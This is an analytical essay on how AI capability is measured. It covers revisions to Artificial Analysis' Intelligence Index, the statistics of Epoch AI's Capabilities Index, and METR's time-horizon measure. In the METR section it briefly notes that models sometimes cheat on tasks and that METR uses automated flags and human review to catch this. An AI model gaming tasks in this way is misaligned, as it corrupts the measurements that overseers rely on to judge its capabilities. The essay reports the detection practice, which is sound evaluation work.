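| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.1% instead of 39.9% | 10% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | About 90 Elo points higher | 15% | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 69% instead of 60% | 5% | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 points higher | 10% | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 31% instead of 27% | 10% | +0.4 |
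| GDPval-AA | About 45 Elo points lower | 10% | −0.2 |
| Total | | | +5.7 |

Only AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA were already in version 4.1.1. With their old weights, the same results would have put Astra just 1.5 points ahead of Sol. Astra improved most at not making up answers, which had a weight of only 4 percent in 4.1.1, and its one clear decline was on the test with the highest weight.

### Why the company changed the index

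According to press reports, the company's chief executive said that some components had saturated, that its internal results differed from the index's, and that it had no intention of favouring any model. The announcement of version 4.2 adds that Artificial Analysis had been planning version 5 for months. It had held updates back to keep the index stable through major launches, then brought some forward because models were improving so fast.

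Saturation explains only part of this. The six models compared at the start all scored above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, which was a good reason to drop it. But the blogger datamager estimated that Terminal-Bench 2.1 would keep separating the leading models until about October, and τ³-Banking and SciCode until after 2028. Artificial Analysis dropped τ³-Banking in September and SciCode in October. The estimate predates Astra's release and may have overstated how long the tests would remain useful. Still, the company gave reasons other than saturation for replacing τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which covers more kinds of office work and has private tasks.

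The mention of internal results is more worrying. If those results came from better tests, changing the index probably made it more accurate. But the company changed the index after seeing how Astra scored on the old version. If a company revises its index whenever the results differ from what it expected, it can't use the index to find out that its expectations were wrong.

There is little evidence that Artificial Analysis set out to help OpenAI. Anthropic's models took the first two places on AA-Briefcase, the largest addition, and outside groups wrote GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. Version 5 then put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of Astra. But a revision can be biased unintentionally, because someone who has seen the results can easily find good reasons for changes that make the results look right.

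Artificial Analysis could largely avoid the problem by announcing the tests and weights of the next version before it runs any new model on them. It could also publish scores under both versions for a few months, so readers could distinguish a new model's improvement from the effect of the revision.

### Version 5 and the gap between open and closed models

Version 5, released on 28 October, changed the index more than the September versions did. Only 35 percent of its weight comes from tests that version 4.3.2 included in the same form. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 points to 57, the score given in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46.

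Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning its developer lets anyone download it. IT之家 reports that the best open model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points both times, so the gap widened only because Kimi's score fell. However, Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights and had only promised to do so by early November. Among models that people could already download, the best score was 32, which was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

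IT之家 takes the result largely as a sign that version 5 removed inflated scores. On this reading, developers had tuned open models to public questions, and those models lost their advantage when the index relied more on private ones. Alternatively, open models may always have been worse at the harder tasks and different kinds of work in version 5.

The private share of the index rose only from 45 to 60 percent, an increase equal to the weight of a single new test, FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* marks as private. Moreover, Kimi's largest reported deficits were on public tests. The table breaks down its 11-point deficit to GPT-6 Astra. The HLE-Diamond gap is from the table that Moonshot apparently compiled, and the last row is the part of the deficit that the other rows don't account for.

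| Part of the index | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro compared with Astra | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (public) | 15% | 29 points lower | −4.4 |
| HLE-Diamond (public) | 10% | 26 points lower | −2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 10% | 8 points higher | +0.8 |
| The other six tests, five of them private | 65% | 7 points lower on average | −4.8 |

On the three public tests, Kimi trails by a weighted average of 18 points, more than twice its average deficit on the other tests. If private questions had exposed Kimi's weaknesses, its deficit would probably be larger on the other tests. Terminal-Bench-Science is new, so its tasks may not be in any model's training data yet, but HLE-Diamond comes from Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions have been public since 2025.

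Something similar had happened in June, when version 4.1 replaced three tests with harder versions, all of which used public tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, gave GPT-5.5 60 points and the open model Kimi K2.6 54. Under 4.1 the scores were 55 and 43, so the gap doubled without a shift to private tests.

Version 5 also widened the gaps between a single model's effort settings, which let users choose how much work the model puts into a task. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's settings grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled to 20. This is probably because the new tasks reward long, careful work, which spreads all the scores further apart. Contamination is an unlikely cause, since every setting uses the same model with the same training data. If the wider spread doubled a 3-point gap, the result would be 6 points, leaving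 half of the new gap unexplained.

The hard subset of CritPt shows how choosing harder tasks produces such a spread. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If one model solves those 30 and 15 more, and another solves those 30 and 5 more, they score 64 and 50 percent on the full set. On the remaining 40 problems, they score 37.5 and 12.5 percent. The gap grows from 14 points to 25, although neither model's answers have changed.

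Most of the wider gap therefore probably comes from the change in tasks. Contamination may still have raised Kimi's score under 4.3. Comparing models on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty would test this. If a closed model scores 60 percent on the public questions and 55 on the private ones, while an open model scores 58 and 43, the open model has lost 10 points more, which would suggest that it had seen the public questions or very similar ones. If both lose 5 points, the public questions are just easier.

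Artificial Analysis already has material for one such comparison. It had published 600 of the 6,000 questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience. For a model that answers 40 percent correctly, the standard error on 600 questions is 2 percentage points, so a 10-point effect would be easy to see. But the result would apply only to factual questions, and a developer could have trained on public coding tasks without training on these questions.

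New model releases also change the gap. In June, under version 4.1, the best open model was 16 points behind Claude Fable 5. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had cut the gap to 3 points under the same version. A chart of the gap over the year would therefore mix changes in the models with changes in the index.

### Why the versions can't simply be joined

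In January, the best models scored 50 or less on the new version 4.0 of the index, according to VentureBeat. The top score reached 60 in April and 66 by early September, fell to 53 within a week, and was back up to 58 in October. If these scores were treated as a single series, GPT-5.5 in April would rank above Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

The ratio between one model's scores under two versions of the index can't reliably convert other models' scores, because that ratio varies by model. From version 4.1.1 to 4.2, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 55, a ratio of 0.90, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 66 to 57, a ratio of 0.86. The difference between these ratios is too large to come from rounding alone.

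If a new model scores 60 under version 4.2, its score converts to 66.5 on the old scale with Astra as the link between the two scales, or 69.5 with Fable as the link. Fable, the previous best, scored 66 on the old scale, so the new model would lead it by either 0.5 or 3.5 points.

Averaging over several linking models would make the result less arbitrary, but no single factor can be right for every model, because multiplying all the scores by the same number keeps the models in the same order and the revisions changed that order. Claude Opus 5 was 2 points ahead of Astra under version 4.1.1 and 2 points behind under 4.3. With Astra as the link, Opus 5's converted score under 4.3 is 54.7, almost 4 points above its actual score. Subtracting a fixed number of points fails too, because it also preserves the order.

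The errors also add up over several versions. The models scored under two neighbouring versions are mostly recent, so a series from 2024 to 2026 would need many links, each with its own factor.

### The Progress Index

Item response theory is a better way to connect the versions because, when a new test lowers every model's score, it attributes the drop to the test's difficulty and not to the models. The blogger datamager tried this with archived scores from four eras of the index. The official top score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 by the summer of 2026, even though GPT-5.6 had replaced GPT-5. On the blogger's scale, which sets OpenAI's o1 at 1,200, GPT-5 scored 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,900.

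A change of version moved the official scores by 30 percent on average but left the blogger's old scores unchanged, because the blogger's method keeps old scores fixed by design. A better test was to estimate the old models again from a new set of benchmarks, and the results stayed within 1 percent. The speed of progress on this scale is still uncertain. The post gives rates of 302 and 519 points a year, which lead to projected top scores of 2,346 and 2,667 at the end of 2027.

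Artificial Analysis released its own version of this idea, Progress Index v1, alongside version 5. According to IT之家, the Progress Index places the main language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale and draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the method in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index for charts of capability over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

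This division of labour lets the company replace tests in the Intelligence Index without breaking its record of progress. But the charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Under version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Some of the progress in the charts may therefore come from developers offering more expensive settings.

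## The Epoch Capabilities Index: weights fitted to the data

Artificial Analysis' Progress Index draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI fits the ECI's weights to a large table of benchmark scores instead of setting them by hand. It uses the table to estimate how capable each AI model is, how difficult each benchmark is, and how sharply each benchmark separates models.

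### One curve for each benchmark

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams and someone still has to compare them. It relates a student's chance of answering a question correctly to the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI applies the theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability C takes a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, and

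expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope, or discrimination, is how sharply the expected score rises as a model's capability passes that difficulty.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so α(C − D) is 0.37 on WeirdML and 0.97 on ARC-AGI, and its expected scores are 59 and 72 percent.

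| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row is 2.77 divided by the slope, because α(C − D) has to rise by 2.77 for a score to go from 20 to 80 percent.

ARC-AGI separates models better than WeirdML does near ARC-AGI's difficulty, but worse far from it. Between an ECI of 165 and 170, ARC-AGI's expected score rises by only 1 point, from 98.4 to 99.4 percent, while WeirdML's rises by 5. A benchmark has a steep slope when its tasks are about equally hard, because models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a short range of ECI. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler slope.

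### Fitting models and benchmarks together

Epoch AI has only the scores, so it has to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope from them at once. This works because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark.

Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only test 1 and model Z takes only test 2, and each scores 50 percent. Model Y takes both, scoring 80 percent on test 1 and 20 percent on test 2. Y's capability is 13.9 points above the difficulty of test 1 and 13.9 points below that of test 2, so test 2 is 27.7 points harder. Z is therefore 27.7 points more capable than X, although they got the same score and never took the same test.

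With real data, no set of values reproduces every score exactly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI chose the values that minimized the squared errors, with a penalty on extreme values. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Emilia Álvarez and Barry) announced a version that gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. The published ECI is now the average of a model's range, and Epoch AI reports it with a 90 percent credible interval.

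The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that observed scores follow a beta distribution, which never goes below 0 or above 1, around the expected score μ. If s is the benchmark's noise level, the scores have a standard deviation of

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

With s = 0.1, scores scatter by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50 percent, by 6 points when it is 90 percent, and by 2 points when it is 99 percent.

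A model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after Epoch AI puts them on a common scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.99 is compatible with a wide range of capabilities, so four such scores would leave the model's position very uncertain. Epoch AI keeps the extreme scores of models that qualify.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling all of them while halving the slopes leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 2025 paper used another convention, under which GPT-5 scored 2.65. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to describe GPT-5 as 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

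The scores of the two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An error in the estimated distance between the anchors affects the other models' scores. If the estimate is 10 percent too small, a model that should score 170 will score about 172.

### The weights that remain

Imagine a simpler fit that treats each score as the share of successes in some fixed number of yes-or-no trials, which statisticians call a binomial model. If the difficulties and slopes are known, the best estimate of a model's capability is the value of C at which

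α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … = α₁μ₁ + α₂μ₂ + …

where each x is an observed score and each μ is the score expected at that capability. Among models that have taken the same tests, the sum on the left decides the order, and it is a weighted sum with the slopes as weights. A point on ARC-AGI counts 0.21/0.08 = 2.6 times as much as a point on WeirdML.

Suppose model A scores 70 percent on ARC-AGI and 50 percent on WeirdML, and model B scores 50 and 80. B has the higher plain average, 65 to 60, but A scores higher under the binomial fit, 148.9 to 147.3.

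The actual fits modify these weights. Least squares multiplies each slope by μ(1 − μ), so a point on a benchmark where the model should score 95 percent counts less than a fifth as much as it would at 50 percent. In the Bayesian version, a small change near the expected score counts in proportion to

α(1/(4s²) − 1)

so noisy benchmarks lose influence. If ARC-AGI had a noise level of 0.15 and WeirdML one of 0.08 (made-up figures), a point on WeirdML would count 1.4 times as much as a point on ARC-AGI, even though ARC-AGI is steeper. With equal noise, the ratio of 2.6 would remain.

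Weights like these are worth using because they make the estimate of capability more precise, but they don't reflect how much a skill matters. A benchmark of 100 similar tasks tends to count for more per point than one whose tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, even if people have more need for the work in the second benchmark.

People still choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and leaves out Elo-style ratings because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Each benchmark is one entry in the table, whether it has a few dozen tasks or, like MMLU, about 16,000 questions. The 2025 paper acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the answers would be the same.

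The choice of benchmarks can decide which model leads. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a list of that researcher's work, gives September 2026 scores for the general index and for versions restricted to one field. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone.

Google DeepMind, whose own models are on the index, funded the 2025 paper, and some of its researchers helped write it. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product and has published the code, so anyone can leave out benchmarks and refit the index.

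### What the index does well

In 2025, Epoch AI had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible. The fit adjusts for how hard each model's benchmarks were. With so many scores missing, a plain average would have been misleading because it makes no such adjustment.

The index also remains usable after its component benchmarks saturate, because their old scores still connect earlier models to later ones. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch post, therefore calls the index "saturation-proof". That is too strong, because measuring the newest models still requires tests that they can fail. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier places a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, whereas a score of 95 percent places it at 176, give or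 take 4.

Hardly any model does well on new benchmarks, so the scores all come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Epoch AI thinks its method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

The fit used two numbers per benchmark and one per model, and had a typical error of about 10 percentage points. To check the method, Epoch AI repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The estimated rate of progress at the frontier mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on the paper's scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This shows that no small group of benchmarks drives the trend, but the check can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

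Another check compared the index with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A linear fit predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the index had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Some correlation was inevitable because both the index and the time horizon rise with almost every generation of models, but the same is true of the individual benchmarks, and most of them fit less well.

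Epoch AI also looked for signs that companies tune their models to well-known tests. It compared nine recent benchmarks whose results AI companies had published with ten whose results they hadn't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22). With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the index's FAQ, Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight and closed models.

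The forecasts have been reasonably accurate so far. A forecast made with data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just afterwards. Epoch AI chose that date as a hard case. In late 2025 it forecast a rise of 0.55 units a year, roughly 13 to 16 points on today's scale, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses for the conversion. GPT-5 scored 150 on its release in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year.

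### Where the equal intervals come from

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has such equal intervals, and that the linearity Epoch AI describes comes from the assumptions of the ECI's statistical model.

The logistic curve is one of these assumptions. It treats a rise from 80 to 90 percent on any benchmark as exactly twice the gain in capability of a rise from 50 to 60. A straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent would treat the two gains as equal. Epoch AI tried such a line in 2025, and it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did (R² was 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the curve). The scores therefore can't show which way of measuring the gains is right.

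The choice of curve matters little for the broad picture, as Lewis accepts. He replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which discards the intervals between scores, and the ranks correlated with the ECI scores at about 0.97. A chart of several years would look much the same with another reasonable curve. But people also use the index to judge whether the latest jump was bigger than the one before, and the choice of curve can change that judgment.

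The index also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. This assumption helps determine the distances between models on the scale. Suppose everything above 150 on the fitted scale were stretched to twice its length, so that a model at 155 moved to 160 and one at 170 moved to 190. On the original scale, a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 gives expected scores of 27 percent at 145 and 73 percent at 155. On the stretched scale, it reaches 73 percent only at 160, so its curve is steeper below 150 than above. The stretched scale predicts exactly the same benchmark scores and puts the models in the same order, but the fit excludes it because its curves are lopsided.

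If each benchmark could have its own curve relating capability to score, the scores would determine only the order of the models. Psychometricians use a method called Mokken scaling for this case. The curves of real benchmarks do differ in shape. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing yields about 25 percent unless the scoring corrects for it. On a coding benchmark where 16 percent of the tasks are impossible, the maximum score is 84 percent. With a slope of 0.1, the formula would place even a perfect programmer only 17 points above that benchmark's difficulty.

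Lewis's next objection is that people design benchmarks around the models they want to test. A new benchmark is useful if it distinguishes among today's best models and those expected soon, so its makers look for tasks at about that level. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of difficulty, scores on each new benchmark could still rise as fast as scores on the old ones did. The ECI can account for this change by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if the benchmarks' curves really share one shape.

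The subjects tested can also shift. If most new hard benchmarks involve coding, a model unusually good at coding will seem to pull ahead in general capability. Lewis suspects that such a shift explains much of an apparent speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models and reasoning benchmarks arrived together.

His last complaint is that the ECI has too little data. A test of human ability may use hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks, about 200 models and few scores per model. Education researchers have better data for a similar task, called vertical scaling, in which they join tests for different ages into one scale. Yet children's learning seems to speed up or slow down with age depending on the method they use, and the data provide little evidence of which is right.

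### What equal slopes would gain and lose

The ECI's formula resembles Elo's, but it also fits a slope for each benchmark. Gaining 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent, whereas gaining ten ECI points multiplies a model's odds of success by 8.2 on ARC-AGI and by only 2.2 on WeirdML.

A Rasch model, or one-parameter model, is an item response model with the same slope for every item. If all the benchmarks in an index fitted it, each extra point of capability would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. Intervals on the index would then have a definite meaning, as intervals between chess ratings do. The weights in the sum above would also be equal, so models that had taken the same tests would rank in the order of their plain averages.

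The drawback of a common slope is that real benchmarks have very different slopes. With a common slope of 0.13, WeirdML and ARC-AGI would both have an expected score of about 64 percent at ECI 150, instead of 59 and 72 percent respectively. Epoch AI would have to drop or rebuild most of the benchmarks that don't match, and it already has too few links between old and new models.

Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Lewis points out that being twice as likely to solve maths questions doesn't mean being twice as good at maths, and that the two could be related in almost any way that preserves the order. This is again a problem of construct validity, which choosing a different curve cannot solve.

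### What the new fit changes

Lewis wrote three months before the release of the Bayesian version, which handles sparse data better than the old one. A model with few informative scores gets a wide interval, and a noisy benchmark counts for less. The method also estimates typical slopes and noise levels from all the benchmarks together and uses them to inform the estimates for each benchmark.

His other objections still apply. The new version uses the same logistic curve for every benchmark and one number for each model, and people still choose the benchmarks. The credible intervals don't account for uncertainty about these assumptions, so an interval may be narrow even if the logistic curve is wrong and distorts the scale.

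The new version also seems to have a new weakness, which Tim H (2026) described two weeks after the release in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI enters perfect scores as 99.9 percent. It could equally have chosen 99.99 percent, since a test with a few hundred questions can't distinguish the two. But the beta distribution works with the logarithm of the odds, which is 6.9 for 99.9 percent and 9.2 for 99.99 percent. If a benchmark has a noise level of 0.1 and a model should score 95 percent on it, a perfect score pushes the capability estimate up about 1.7 times as strongly when entered as 99.99 percent. The rule about four mid-range scores limits this effect, because those scores keep the estimate from moving far.

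Epoch AI addresses some of the criticism itself. It says that ECI values mean nothing in isolation, that they may shift whenever new data arrives, and that a specialised model can score low despite excelling in its field. Companies may report only their flattering results, so Epoch AI also includes results from its own tests and independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are flattering.

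Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a gain of 10 points would quadruple the time horizon anywhere on the scale. The steps from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150 are equal in ECI points, but the second would add four times as many hours of human work to the time horizon. Epoch AI's warning is correct, but it leaves open why progress should count as linear in ECI points.

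### One dimension or several

A single number makes sense only if models that are better at one thing are mostly better at others, and this is generally true. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period will seem to agree. This agreement can be misleading. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, two tests correlated positively across all models but negatively among the well-known ones. The single dimension is therefore more reliable for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 than for ranking this autumn's five best models.

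Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed the general dimension from the scores and found that the next pattern was strength in coding together with weakness in vision and mathematics, which is typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The same pattern appears in the errors of the index. In the 2025 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

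The pattern has persisted in later Claude models, though their weakness in mathematics may be fading. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general ECI on the mathematics version of the index. Two models with the same general ECI can so suit different buyers, and the index for a single field will often be more useful than the general one.

The single dimension is much harder to defend when humans are included, because no single order of difficulty fits both people and AI models. Most people solve nearly all of the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do no better than chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while many AI models show the reverse.

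Researchers outside Epoch AI therefore built a version with four abilities per test-taker, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, a₁ to a₄, as well as a difficulty d and a fixed score g that guessing would earn:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The test-takers include humans at nine skill levels, from average people to committees of experts. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

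| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best models compared with humans, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since nobody ran these tests on recent models |

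The second row is easy to misread because the science benchmarks mostly reward broad recall. The best model scored 81 percent on a chemistry test where experts in the relevant field scored 43 percent, but this doesn't mean the model is a better chemist.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a one-dimensional fit to the same data. But the data included humans and the puzzles that humans find easy, which a single dimension was bound to fit badly, so the result is weaker evidence that an index of AI models alone needs four dimensions.

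Fitting more dimensions also requires more data, and only 6 percent of the table was full. When the researchers ran the fit several times without further assumptions, different runs produced different abilities, so they had to add two rules. Experts must be at least as good as generalists at everything, and each new release in a family of models, such as Claude Opus, should usually improve on the previous one. With these rules, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but four runs still placed the human groups differently. In those four, average people rank above the best models in fluid intelligence instead of below them.

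The second rule makes this version less suitable for measuring progress. If a new model has few scores, part of its apparent improvement comes from the assumption that new models improve. Epoch AI's one-dimensional index does not use release dates, so an upward trend in it has to come from the scores.

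## METR's time horizon: task results converted into human working time

Epoch AI chose the zero point and unit of its index, so a ten-point gain means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. METR's time horizon uses almost the same S-shaped curve but is expressed in hours of human work. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues, and its chart of rising horizons became famous well beyond the field. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete for the longest horizon and that investors study the chart for signs that the boom is slowing.

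The time horizon combines the two kinds of measure. Programs score most of the individual tasks, as they do on Terminal-Bench. But the headline number also depends on which tasks METR collected, how long it estimates they take people, and which curve it fits to the results.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR first determines how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, gives them the same instructions as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, not the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give. If nobody succeeds at a task, METR estimates its length.

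The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It combines three benchmarks because no single one covers a wide enough range of difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the tasks in the original paper had to be easy enough for GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). The 66 easiest tasks take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, and the last five, from RE-Bench, are AI research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

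A model then attempts each task six to eight times, and an automatic check usually determines whether it passed. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts in which the model may have cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change those results.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's passes and failures. If t is the length of a task,

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

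When t equals h, the probability is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory again, but a task's difficulty comes from human times instead of the models' scores. METR can therefore fit each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of old ones, whereas it can change their Epoch Capabilities Index scores or Elo ratings.

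For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours, and METR's published values imply a slope of about 0.6. On a three-hour task, (t/h)^β is 0.25^0.6, or 0.435, so the model should succeed 1/1.435 = 70 percent of the time. On a 48-hour task it should succeed 30 percent of the time. Setting P to 80 percent and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 1.2 hours

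The horizon is 12 hours at 50 percent reliability and a little over one hour at 80 percent. With a slope of 1.2, the 80 percent horizon would have been 3.8 hours.

The curve describes the average success rate over many tasks, but on an individual task a model often succeeds every time or fails every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

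METR (2026) also weights tasks within the suite. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 in each, and each task gets a weight of 1/√n, where n is the size of its family. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts four times as much as a family of one. It would count 16 times as much if tasks were weighted equally, and the same if families were. The weights matter far less than the choice of tasks. METR found that removing the weights changes horizons by less than 10 percent.

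### Hours or doublings

Hours have a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. Hours also have a meaning outside the benchmark, so if METR replaces its tasks next year, the new ones will still have lengths in hours. Neither property shows that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

Lewis, who doubted that the Epoch Capabilities Index has equal intervals, raises a similar objection to time horizons. He compared models' horizons with the share of METR's tasks they completed and found that each doubling of the horizon corresponded to an increase of about 6 percentage points in that share. At that rate, completing one more of the 228 tasks lengthens any horizon by about 5 percent, which is 11 seconds for GPT-4, whose horizon is about three and a half minutes, and 37 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

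The choice between hours and doublings matters most for the latest models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in hours, this gain of 426 minutes exceeded all earlier AI progress combined. It was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than 6 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and about 8 points of raw score by Lewis' rule. The comparison in hours also depends on the success rate. On the 80 percent horizon, the gain was only about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress.

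Lewis suspects that the exponential growth comes from how people work rather than from AI. A slightly harder task often takes a person several times as long, and a less able person takes several times as long as a more able one on the same task. He points out that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors at tasks taken from METR's own code, though hardly anyone would call them ten times better programmers. (Part of that gap must come from already knowing the code.) If each equal step in ability changes people's working time by a constant factor, then each equal step in a model's ability should multiply its horizon by a constant factor, and the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of ability.

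The best argument for using hours is economic. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone who wants to know how much work a model could replace may care about the absolute number of hours, which a logarithmic scale obscures. Lewis accepts that the choice is partly a matter of interpretation, because both versions of the chart contain the same data. Doublings seem clearly better for judging how big an advance a new model is, since hours lead to the absurd result for Opus 4.6. But there is no independent evidence that each doubling is an equal step in ability either.

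METR bases its own conclusions mostly on how fast the time horizon doubles. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a January note on the measure's limitations that the long-run doubling time is more important than any model's exact horizon (METR, 2026).

### What METR says the horizon leaves out

The same note corrects several common misreadings. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much sooner. It also doesn't mean that a company can hand over every shorter task. The contractors whom METR timed had never seen the projects before, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code. Some work is also worth automating only if the success rate is 98 percent or more.

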